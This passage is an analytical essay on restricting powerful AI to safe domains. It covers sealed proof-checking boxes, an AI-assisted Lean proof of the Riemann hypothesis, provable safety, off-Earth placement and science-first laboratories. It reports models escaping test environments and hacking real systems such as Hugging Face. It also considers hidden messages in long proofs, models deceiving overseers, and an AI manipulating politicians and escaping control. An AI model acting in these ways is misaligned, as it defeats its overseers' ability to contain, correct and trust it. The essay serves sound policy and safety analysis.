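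Interactive proofs avoid this difficulty. In an interactive proof, a weak but trusted verifier tests a powerful, untrusted prover with a series of random challenges. A common illustration uses a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind verifier who suspects that the balls are identical. The verifier hides the balls, swaps them or leaves them alone at random, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A prover who can see the colours can always answer correctly. If the balls were identical, the prover could only guess, and would get 20 rounds right about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, the verifier can therefore be almost certain that the balls differ, despite being unable to see the difference.

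Around 1990, computer scientists proved that interactive proofs can settle any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it took an astronomically long time. (In technical terms, the class IP equals the class PSPACE.) These problems include finding perfect play in many board games, extended to boards of any size, and determining whether a problem has no solution shorter than a given length.

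The operators can use this tool to read out a unique solution piece by piece. They first ask whether there is a solution shorter than 200 bits, then one shorter than 100, and so on until they know the exact length of the shortest. Next they ask whether any solution of that length begins with a 0. The first bit is 0 if the verifier becomes convinced that one does, and 1 if it becomes convinced that none does. They repeat this for each later bit, so a 100-bit solution takes 100 such questions. The system has only a negligible chance of getting a false answer past the verifier, but it can refuse to answer.

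Nobody knows how practical this would be. The system might need far more computing power to answer the verifier's challenges than to solve the original problem. The people running it would also have to state their problem mathematically. The most ambitious use proposed is to specify molecular machines in this way and use them to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI, but the proposal leaves open whether anyone could write the specification. The easier uses it lists include verified software and better components for AI systems, but also finding software vulnerabilities and breaking ciphers, because a checker can also verify that an attack works.

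All these schemes also assume that the AI stays isolated, but AI systems have sometimes escaped restricted environments their developers built. Isolation is needed even when the question is harmless. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) retells a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware to work on the problem.

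| What leaves the box | What a hostile system could still choose | What people get |
|---|---|---|
| Free answers from an oracle | Everything in the answer | Designs, advice and explanations |
| A few unchecked bits | Which option to recommend | A recommendation they cannot verify |
| One checked bit | Whether to hand over a proof it has found | Certainty that a theorem is true |
| A unique checked solution | Whether to answer each question | A design that meets a formal specification |
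| A published proof | Which valid proof to give, and how to write it | The theorem and, if they can follow it, the reasoning |

### The Riemann hypothesis, proved in public

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of Alice's example that he had found with Claude. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns prime numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1896 that there are roughly *x*/ln *x* primes below a large number *x*. A better estimate, the integral of 1/ln *t* from 2 to *x*, gives about 78,627 primes below a million. The true count is 78,498, so the estimate is off by 129. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of *x*, which is 1,000 when *x* is a million.

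Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code and a short letter, but no conventional paper. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that an attempt at a readable version exceeded 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

Volunteers needed only a day to check it. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof met four conditions. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

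1. The formal statement had to express what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how it entered Mathlib before anyone had a proof.
2. The code had to compile without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. The theorem that the code proves had to be exactly the one in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them and found that they matched.
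4. Every logical step had to be valid. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof. Two of them come with formal proofs of their own that they cannot accept a false one, as long as set theory is sound.

On the day of the release, Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules had compiled and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker took under 28 minutes to check the entire proof. This strongly supports Alice's idea that a small trusted program can judge the work of a much more capable system, even when a proof is too long for anyone to read.

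The rest of her scheme was missing. Lean source files can contain code that runs when somebody compiles them. Because of this risk, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran the final checks on an inert export of the proof, out of reach of any malicious code in the sources. But dozens of people had already compiled the sources. Sutherland also ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which is from the same family as the system that found the proof. This gives no reason to doubt the theorem, because other people reproduced the results with other tools. However, a box designed for a possibly hostile system would not have let the code out, or let a related system help with the checking.

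Alice's box would also have prevented the conversation that produced the proof, because its user would have submitted the bare statement and waited. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge recalls having the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting and guiding Claude to the right analogue. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". The letter's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI had announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November.

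A one-bit report can also lose discoveries other than the proof it checks for. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to work on the same problem, the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it but found a different new result, which it offered to write up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate. Two of the company's mathematicians then examined the work, while another employee and Claude produced a Lean version. Alice's checker would have reported 0, so nobody would have heard about the new result.

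### What one bit would have been worth

For some purposes, a one-bit answer, true or false, would have been enough. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Those results now hold without the "if", and they would hold even if the proof had been destroyed and only the one-bit answer released.

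But most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis and wanted a proof mainly for the new ideas it would need, which a one-bit report does not contain. Even the published proof has not yet supplied many. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Williams thinks the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

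A bare answer may even do some harm. In September 2026, before AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that AI might solve it in a way that spoiled it as a source of further advances. He had hoped that AI tools would both solve the problem and prepare the next round of progress (Tao, 2026). A single checked bit would be the extreme case of what worried him, since it would settle a famous question and leave people nothing to study.

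Developers have published AI proofs in several forms, which Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks by how well people have digested them. Alpöge and two colleagues relied heavily on AI to write a human-readable proof about one set of fluid equations. Alpöge and one of those colleagues also produced a proof about a related set, which is technically readable but still needs to be written up properly. The Riemann proof exists only in Lean, and Tao expects it to take some time to digest. Mathematicians have started on it, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about it.

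People learn from a published proof, write software based on it and presumably use other AIs to explain it. This makes the proof more valuable than a one-bit answer, but also harder to contain. If the 17 million lines average 40 characters each, they take up more than five billion bits. The rules of Lean and the requirements of the argument fix most of those bits, but whoever writes a valid proof can still choose its route, its intermediate results and how it is written. A checker confirms that the theorem follows, but doesn't limit what else those choices might convey.

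As a compromise, a developer could release the verdict first and the proof only after separate tools have shortened it and rewritten it in a standard form. This would give mathematicians something to read and leave a hostile author less control over the text. However, mathematicians would have to wait for the proof, and no one has shown how many of the author's hidden choices the rewriting would remove.

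### Effects outside mathematics so far

Bob asked what proving the Riemann hypothesis would do for the world. Yates thinks the proof won't change many people's lives or bring any sudden new technology. He adds that later applications are possible, since understanding the atom also had little practical use until nuclear power arrived.

Many people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to affect encryption, which relies on prime numbers. Sophie Schmieg's explainer for Key Material, *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026), describes the effect as "nothing at all". To make a key for RSA, a widely used encryption method, a computer picks large random numbers until it hits a prime. About one in 355 odd numbers of 1,024 bits is prime, so the computer can expect to try a few hundred. This estimate follows from the prime number theorem, proved in 1896, so cryptographers could make it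 long before anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

The proof has had a larger effect on what people expect from AI. According to Williams, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might arrive around 2050. Yudkowsky's character Bob had dismissed the hypothesis as no help in saving the world, but Yudkowsky now calls its proof the result that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including building better AI. Williams considers that possible but says the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

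Alice's box would not have prevented this effect either. Every rival laboratory, investor and government would have learned from a single 1 beside the Riemann hypothesis that somebody had a system capable of proving it. The later one-bit proposal notes that public knowledge of such a capability would probably draw more investment into AI.

### Extending proof to engineering

*Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, proposes extending proof checking from theorems to software and machines. People would specify what a system must and must not do. A powerful AI would then write a program and a proof that the program meets those requirements, and a simple checker would check the proof. The finished system would run the program, not the AI that wrote it, so nobody would have to trust that AI. The paper also proposes hardware that runs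 only code with a valid proof.

In 2009, a team in Australia proved without AI that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. The code was only about 8,700 lines long, but the proof took years of specialist work. AI that can write millions of lines of valid proof could do much of that work, which makes Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal considerably more plausible than it was in 2023. But the seL4 proof depends on the processor working as designed, and writing proofs faster doesn't remove that kind of assumption.

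Safeguarded AI, a programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched in 2024 under David Dalrymple, set out to apply a similar method to physical systems. The method needs a mathematical model of the part of the world that the AI will affect, a specification of acceptable outcomes in that model, and a verifier. The AI would propose a way of running, for example, an electricity grid, and supply a proof that the chance of a bad outcome stays below an agreed limit. A gatekeeper would let the AI operate only if the proof passed.

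Engineers can specify exactly that a power grid's frequency must stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. They can also model the power stations, the transmission lines and the range of likely demand, and an AI might prove that its controller keeps the frequency within those limits in every case the model covers. If a storm then brings down two lines that the model treats as independent, the proof is still valid for the model, but it doesn't show that the controller will keep the real grid within the limits.

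The main objection to provable safety is that somebody must first turn "this is safe" into a mathematical statement. Experts had to vet the formal wording even for the Riemann hypothesis, which involves only mathematical ideas. "This medicine will not harm patients" has no comparable formal statement. To prove it, researchers would need a mathematical model of the human body that captured every way the medicine might do damage, and building that model would already solve much of the problem. For "this plan is good for society", people don't even agree on what to formalise.

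An AI could help write the specifications, but Bob's objection would then apply again. A system that drafts both the requirements and the solution can leave out a requirement that its solution breaks, and the checker will find nothing wrong. People would have to review the requirements, and their approval would be weaker evidence if the system knew what they tend to overlook.

Supporters can reply that a partial guarantee is still useful. A proof that a controller never exceeds a set voltage rules out one kind of accident, whatever the controller's designer intended. It also gives engineers a written list of assumptions to test against the real grid. Reviewers can read a specification of a few pages and leave millions of lines of code to the checker. The method therefore suits chips, operating systems and well-understood machinery much better than medicine or public policy.

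### Distance and work in space

Hardly anyone has written about moving AI off Earth to make it safe. The best-known example is Yudkowsky's chamber on the Moon, which he used as a step in an argument, not as a plan. The case for moving AI off Earth has to come mostly from what engineers know about operating distant machines.

Distance makes it harder for a system to physically affect anything on Earth, but it doesn't limit what the system can say in its messages. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to arrive from the Moon and between 3 and 22 minutes from Mars, depending on the planets' positions. That delay adds little protection, because operators on Earth could get a longer one by holding every answer for a day before reading it. A locked building with no network connection would also keep a system away from other machines, for far less money, and technicians could walk in and switch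 it off.

The delay also slows supervision. If a machine on Mars sends a picture of a hazard and waits for instructions, the exchange takes at least 6 minutes and can take 44. NASA's Perseverance rover drives at about 4 centimetres a second, so in that time it could cover anywhere from 14 to more than 100 metres. Its operators must either make it wait or let it decide for itself. The further away a machine is, the more autonomy it needs to get anything done, and the later people learn about its mistakes. Autonomy makes AI harder to control, so sending an AI to Mars would tend to increase one of the risks that domain restriction is meant to reduce.

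Current Mars rovers avoid the worst of this conflict because their onboard AI is narrow. Perseverance has driven most of its distance using navigation software that steers it around rocks. Another program picks out interesting rocks for its instruments to examine, without waiting for scientists on Earth. Neither program has any information about people, and a bad decision could at worst lose NASA an expensive rover.

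In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Claude, a general-purpose AI model, to plan two drives for the Perseverance rover, totalling a little over 450 metres. Claude studied images from orbit and proposed a series of points for the rover to drive through. The engineers tested the resulting commands on a virtual copy of the rover before sending them to Mars. Although the rover was on another planet, this was an ordinary output restriction, because the model stayed on Earth and its plan had to pass a check before the rover moved.

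Space exploration meets some of the conditions for a remote domain quite well. It requires little modelling of humans, and a rover on Mars has no direct way to affect people. This would change if the work expanded from studying rocks to mining them and manufacturing parts. An AI that ran a self-sustaining factory on another planet would have its own energy and materials, and people on Earth would have no quick way to take them back.

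Several companies plan to put AI computers in orbit around the Earth for solar power. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025, with two test satellites due in early 2027, and SpaceX asked American regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites. Both companies cite the constant sunlight in orbit, and neither presents its plan as a way of containing AI. The satellites would not isolate the models running on them, because they would have to stay in close contact with the ground to be useful to customers. Operators could still cut the radio links or send a shutdown command, but they could no longer send someone to unplug the machine.

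## Keeping general AI in the laboratory for science first

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which built AlphaFold and Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. In April 2026 the video journalist Cleo Abram asked him what AI had gained and lost as companies turned from scientific tools to consumer products. He said that in his ideal world, scientists would have built the most general systems slowly and together, while the public benefited from many more tools like AlphaFold.

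Science-first use would reserve companies' existing general-purpose models for research. It would not require anyone to invent a new kind of AI or isolate one from the outside world.

### What Hassabis said

The line people usually quote is from 2025, when Hassabis told the Guardian that he would have preferred to keep AI "in the lab for longer" and build more tools like AlphaFold, according to Briefly's *Demis Hassabis on our AI future*. Abram reads the remark back to him in the 2026 interview, Huge Conversations' *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO*. Hassabis agrees with her account and then describes the alternative in more detail.

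He compares it to CERN, the particle physics laboratory that its member states fund jointly. The best scientists would have collaborated on the last stages of building AGI and made sure they understood each step. He thinks this might have taken "a decade or even two decades longer". Meanwhile, developers could have used some of the same algorithms in specialised systems that searched for cures, energy sources and new materials.

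In this version, scientists study the general system while specialised systems do the useful work. But by late 2026, general-purpose models were proving famous theorems themselves, so a laboratory that only studied them would give up a lot of science. A supporter today would more likely keep Hassabis's cautious timetable for release but let the general models do research in the meantime.

Hassabis says the field took a different course partly because language turned out to be easier than researchers had expected. They had thought AI might need one, two or three more breakthroughs to handle language and abstract concepts, but it was enough to combine transformers, a neural network design from Google, with some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Several laboratories were experimenting with such systems when OpenAI scaled one up and released it as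 ChatGPT in November 2022. He thinks nobody foresaw the response because developers were so aware of the models' flaws that they underestimated how useful the public would find the models. Companies have since been locked in what he calls a "ferocious commercial pressure race", intensified by rivalry between the United States and China.

A few weeks before ChatGPT's release, Hassabis said, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", as Perrigo (2025) recalls in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. But his support for a pause depends on what other companies do. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, and he replied "I think so", according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He also told Abram that public release has advantages, including testing by millions of users.

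### Why withhold a model that already works

AlphaFold shows how a scientific benefit can spread without everyone using the model behind it. In 2021 Hassabis's team was discussing a service that would predict protein structures on request. He realized during the meeting that DeepMind could predict the structures of all 200 million or so known proteins itself. At ten seconds each, the job would take one machine about 63 years, so 63 machines could finish it in about a year. DeepMind put the predictions in a free database. It also published the program, but a biologist who looks up a structure doesn't need to run it.

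A laboratory could treat a general-purpose model the same way, running it on open problems and publishing the results. This works best for questions that scientists can list in advance. But a chemist designing a drug has to see the prediction for one version of a molecule before choosing the next. For work like that, the laboratory could let outside scientists apply for time on the model, as astronomers apply for time on a telescope.

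Science-first use also avoids some problems with the other restrictions. Under it, Alpöge and Claude could still have worked out the Riemann proof in conversation, which a one-bit box would have prevented. Because a general-purpose model has information about people, it could also help with alignment research, which Hubinger doubted STEM AI could do.

A small group of users is easier to supervise. If a laboratory has 500 researchers who each send the model 40 requests a day, automated monitors can screen all 20,000 daily exchanges and staff can read every suspicious one. A product with 100 million users at the same rate would produce 4 billion exchanges a day. These counts somewhat understate the work of monitoring the laboratory, since a single request can set an agent working for days, but the difference is still very large.

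Waiting also keeps more options open. A company that withholds a model this year can still release it next year, but it will struggle to withdraw one that hospitals and banks have built into their systems. If a laboratory discovers that its model has been deceiving its overseers, it can suspend a few hundred research projects without interrupting wage payments.

### Plans for a shared laboratory

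In a Financial Times essay in April 2023, Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups who later chaired the British government's AI taskforce, proposed a closed laboratory for advanced AI. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) summarises the essay as a call for AI companies to cooperate, invest more in alignment and accept some government oversight. Hogarth's most concrete idea was the "Island", a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks, where experts would build the most advanced AI. Attempts to build it elsewhere would be illegal, and companies could sell a system "off-island" only if it was provably safe. Hogarth cited CERN as a precedent for taking the profit motive out of research and putting an intergovernmental organisation in charge.

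Nobody knows how to state "this general-purpose model is safe" as a theorem, so the Island might never release anything. To put science first, the Island would need a separate rule for releasing results, so that proofs and drug candidates could leave long before the system that found them.

Later in 2023, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy and colleagues, proposed giving a single institution the exclusive right to train models above a set amount of computation, with a global moratorium on such training everywhere else. *Taking control* (2023) adds that the consortium would have closed facilities, an isolated network, security clearances and regular tests for vulnerabilities. Governments would establish it, with democratic oversight, and the benefits of safe systems would be shared worldwide. Its staff would study how to control very capable AI. The consortium would restrict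 who builds such systems but would not reserve them for fields like biology or mathematics.

CERN is a better model for governing these facilities than for deciding what they publish. Its founding convention requires it to make its results generally available, which is safe partly because a journal article doesn't give readers the means to build a 27-kilometre collider. But anyone who obtains an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can run a copy of it, so the Island and the consortium would have to keep secret much of what CERN would publish.

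Recent European plans use the name "CERN for AI" for a project with different aims. *CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes a joint European effort to develop trustworthy AI and build Europe's own models. CFG hopes these models would support a European technology industry, so they would have to be used outside the laboratory. Other companies could still build their own. CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* warns that a public project could lose the competition for talent and that the EU often delivers infrastructure late. A consortium with exclusive rights would presumably find hiring easier, because researchers who wanted to build the most advanced systems could not do so elsewhere.

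| Plan | Who may build the most advanced AI | What may leave | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's ideal | Leading scientists, working together | Specialised tools and their results straight away; general AI much later | The scientists, as they come to understand each step |
| The Island | Experts in one sealed facility | Systems that are provably safe | An intergovernmental organisation |
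| Multinational AGI Consortium | Only the consortium, above a computing threshold | The benefits of safe systems | Governments, with democratic oversight |
| European CERN for AI | A European public project, alongside private companies | European models and research | European institutions and governments |

### What companies did in 2026

The leading AI companies kept selling general-purpose models in 2026 but limited access to some of the newest. In April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to find and fix flaws in important software. The same month, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, to customers it had vetted. In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's safety record. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that his examples included holding Mythos back for four months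 and turning away companies controlled from China.

Researchers did use some of the strongest models for science before the public had access to them. Mills notes that Alpöge used an unreleased research version of Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. But AI companies also use models internally to write code and improve their own technology.

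Mills reported on 24 November, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced future models and use them only internally, and whether to train new models at all. One possibility was to keep the models internal but give outsiders access through products for science, mathematics, business and other fields. This would be closer to domain restriction, though business alone covers most of the economy.

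Six days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation and described steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. He rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Several of the steps restricted access or slowed development:

- Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that it had also limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.
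- It had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of learning from a very large body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* gives the main reasons as protecting the weights and improving alignment.
- For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future AI more capable. Amodei called this an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

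Some critics thought the steps were much too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) recalls comparing AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and describing Amodei as proposing to slow to 50 km/h. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, was more favourable about the wait. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the wait applying throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. They estimated a median delay of about two weeks to the full automation of that research and about four weeks to the automation of nearly all white-collar work. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggested for legislation, the delays rose to about two months for AI research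 and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. In the model, the six-week pretraining delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated this delay.

These measures differ in whether they limit the field of work or only the people who have access.

| Measure | What it limits | Is it a domain restriction? |
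|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview for selected organisations | Users and purpose | Partly, but computer security is not a remote domain |
| GPT-Rosalind for vetted customers | Users and field | Yes for that model, while OpenAI's general-purpose models stay on sale |
| Refusing companies controlled from China | Users | No |
| Pausing general release | Users | No |
| Delaying pretraining | When training starts | No |
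| Waiting 14 days before capabilities research | One field of research, for two weeks | Yes, but it blocks one field and allows all others |
| Keeping models internal | Users | No, unless employees may use them only for science |

Amodei's wait also raises a problem for any rule that reserves AI for science, because machine learning is itself a science. If a laboratory may use its best model for any research, it can use that model to design a stronger one, which can then help design another. The laboratory could follow the rule and still produce the rapid self-improvement that many of the rule's supporters fear. To prevent this, the rule would have to exclude research on AI capabilities for as long as it was in force, which would be much stricter than a 14-day wait.

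This exclusion would be hard to define. A model that helps with alignment research might find a training method that makes its successor both more honest and more capable. Excluding all AI research would give up one of the main advantages over STEM AI, but allowing safety research would require someone to decide for each project which capability gains to accept as side effects.

### How far it addresses each harm

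Keeping a model in the laboratory leaves fewer places where it could escape human control, but it doesn't change the model's aims or abilities. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. CyberScoop reports that models from several companies already escaped internal testing environments over the summer of 2026, and that some hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective. According to Mills, unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in one of the best-known incidents.

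Scientific work could also give a model some of the access it would need to cause trouble. A computational biologist may want the model to run code on a large cluster, search the internet and order laboratory supplies. If it works on AI research, it may need access to the code that trains its successor. Science-first use therefore works best when combined with output restrictions, such as an isolated network and a short list of approved tools. These restrictions would make the model less convenient for scientists, but they could still talk to it.

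Science-first use is better suited to addressing the passive kind of loss of control, where people gradually hand over important decisions. A police force cannot come to depend on a model it cannot use, and employers cannot replace their clerks or programmers with it. As long as the rule holds, a withheld model would have almost no direct effect on ordinary work and government. The rule would not reverse the effects of models already on the market. Inside the laboratory, scientists could still lose work to the model or come to rely on its judgement about which projects to pursue.

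The effect on misuse depends on how many people can use the model. If one person in 100,000 would try to use it for a serious attack, a product with 100 million users would reach 1,000 of them. A laboratory with 500 researchers would probably have none, even before it vetted anyone. But a dishonest researcher might face fewer safeguards than a member of the public, because laboratories may relax their filters for legitimate work on pathogens or computer security. A thief who copied the weights could avoid the laboratory's rules entirely, so Anthropic's work on protecting weights matters even for a model it never intends to sell.

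Science-first use doesn't prevent dangerous discoveries, and could make them more common by concentrating the most capable systems on research. But it gives the laboratory a chance to review results before anyone outside sees them. A committee could publish a new vaccine design and hold back the details of a more transmissible virus found during the same project. The committee would have to recognise the danger, though, and the researchers would already know what they had found.

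### Who controls the laboratory

A closed laboratory would give a small group exclusive use of the strongest AI. Hassabis estimates that the public now has technology only three to six months behind what is in the laboratories. Keeping general models back for another decade or two would make that gap far wider. People outside would know less about what AI could do and have less time to prepare for its eventual release. The owners would also be strongly tempted to use the AI outside science. A company could ask its research model to plan a takeover, predict what a regulator will do next or look for weaknesses in a rival's software.

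Supporters can reply that companies already hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell, so releasing some models doesn't end the concentration of power. A science-first rule would reduce that concentration if it also applied to the companies, because it would forbid them to use their models for a takeover. Keeping models internal, the option that Anthropic and OpenAI employees are debating, is worse on this point because it would withhold the models from the public without limiting what the companies do with them.

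The Island and the consortium would address private power by putting public bodies in charge. But governments have their own reasons to use advanced AI outside science, especially for intelligence and war. CERN's convention rules out work for military requirements, and an AI consortium could adopt the same rule, but its members would find it much harder to keep, because a general-purpose model that helps physicists could also be used to look for weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks. If the consortium were the only legal developer, it would also have no competitor to expose its mistakes.

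Outside scrutiny could help under either kind of ownership. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access to its models similar to that of its employees. Amodei wants a law requiring such arrangements at all frontier companies. He also thinks governments should be able to block internal training and deployment as well as public releases. Lifland supports both ideas. He expects disputes over when to block a model, because methods for assessing the risks are still poor, but he prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

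Publishing results would spread some of the laboratory's knowledge, as the AlphaFold database does, but outsiders would learn little about the model itself. Independent researchers who study how AI deceives people, for instance, need to experiment on the model directly. The laboratory could offer them time on it under the same scheme as visiting biologists. Admitting more people would make it harder for the owners to hide a problem, but also harder to keep the weights and any dangerous findings secure.

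## The case against restricting by domain

Critics of domain restriction disagree about whether it permits too much or too little. Yudkowsky and his allies want governments to forbid superintelligence in every field, including science. OpenAI and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want people throughout society to use AI as it improves, because they expect that experience to make everyone safer.

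### Too weak to help or too strong to be safe

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, answer the question *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?* in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They begin with an idea they had heard from senior people in AI. A company would build an AI with superb rhetorical skills and use it to convince politicians worldwide to ban dangerous AI. The AI would only talk, so it would never need to control a robot or work in a biology laboratory.

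Yudkowsky and Soares dislike this plan on ethical grounds. They also think it fails for a reason that applies to most plans for using powerful AI on harmless tasks. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI that could stop other developers from building dangerous superintelligence would need broad and very powerful abilities.
2. An AI with those abilities would be dangerous unless its developers had aligned it, however harmless its task.
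3. Nobody yet knows how to align such an AI.
4. An AI too narrow or weak to be dangerous would leave other developers free to build superintelligence.
5. Therefore, no AI that people can safely build today would end the danger.

The persuasion plan shows why Yudkowsky and Soares think a harmless-sounding task can require broad abilities. If one world leader came out of a meeting with the AI holding completely different views, few others would agree to go next. To succeed anyway, the AI would have to predict how wary people might react and steer them towards an outcome they were trying to avoid. Yudkowsky and Soares think this takes general reasoning, which the AI could also use to escape its operators' control. If ordinary arguments can persuade politicians, people can make those arguments now without the AI.

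Critics compare restricting an AI to scientific domains to training one to drive red cars. It may well be able to drive blue cars too, and a plan that relied on its being unable to would be foolish. The analogy works well against a rule that merely tells a general-purpose model to stick to science, since the model keeps all its other skills. It is weaker against specialised tools such as AlphaFold, because a car's colour makes no difference to driving, while predicting a protein's shape and deceiving a person require very different knowledge.

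Yudkowsky and Soares also contrast ChatGPT with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue had little effect on the economy, whereas ChatGPT led people to expect a huge one. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to generality. Conversation can touch on almost anything, so a chatbot needs much broader knowledge than a chess program. They expect any AI that could reshape the world on its own to be even more general.

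Chess is a convenient example for this argument because winning at it has few uses. AlphaFold is also narrow, but biologists everywhere use its predictions, so a narrow system can have a large effect if its one problem matters enough. AlphaFold doesn't refute the argument, though, because a database of protein structures doesn't stop anyone from building superintelligence.

Critics object to an AI that only outputs proofs for the same reason Bob objected to the provability oracle, which is that nobody can name a theorem that would stop the next developer. They accuse supporters of such plans of changing their account of the AI to suit the question. When asked about danger, supporters describe an AI with tightly limited outputs, but when asked how it would save the world, they imagine that those outputs could achieve almost anything.

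### Science under an enforced rule

The argument assumes that the restricted AI has to stop other developers. Many people who favour domain restriction want less from it. A government might want new medicines from AI and rely on inspectors and controls on computer chips to prevent superintelligence. A safe, specialised tool would then be enough, even if it did nothing about rival developers.

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate this reply. They accept that a worldwide regime permitting only proof-finding AI could perhaps work, but say the safety would then come entirely from enforcing the rule, not from the AI. They are right, but this is no objection for someone who only wanted the proofs. The disagreement is then about whether a ban on superintelligence, such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty, should make an exception for scientific AI more powerful than today's. Patients and researchers would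 lose less under a ban with this exception, which might win it more support, but inspectors would have more to check.

By this argument, a STEM AI or a sealed proof-finder might be safe but would leave other developers free to continue. A general-purpose model reserved for science would still be dangerous unless its developers had aligned it.

The premise that a safe AI would leave other developers free is also less certain than the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have found no narrow plan that would work and suspect there is a reason for this, which is some evidence for the premise but not proof. They are also looking for an AI that could solve the problem alone, but a specialised system might design chips that make a treaty easier to enforce, and governments could use it alongside many other measures.

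Finally, the case for restricting AI by domain rests on the assumption that a narrow scientific AI can be harmless, but the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that scientific knowledge can itself be dangerous.

### Learning by releasing AI gradually

OpenAI wants to avoid a long period in which only a laboratory has experience with powerful AI. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it argued that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to see what AI does, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes were still fairly low.

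OpenAI explained its reasoning more fully in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), which contrasts two views of progress. In the first, AI will jump suddenly from toy problems to changing the world, so developers can only rehearse for that moment and treat today's systems as more dangerous than they look. OpenAI says it took this approach in 2019, when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. In the second, each system is a modest step beyond the last, so people can learn how to make the next one safe by using the current one. OpenAI now holds this second view and calls its policy iterative deployment. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but credits it with leading the company to this policy.

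Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He argued that OpenAI's new position favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

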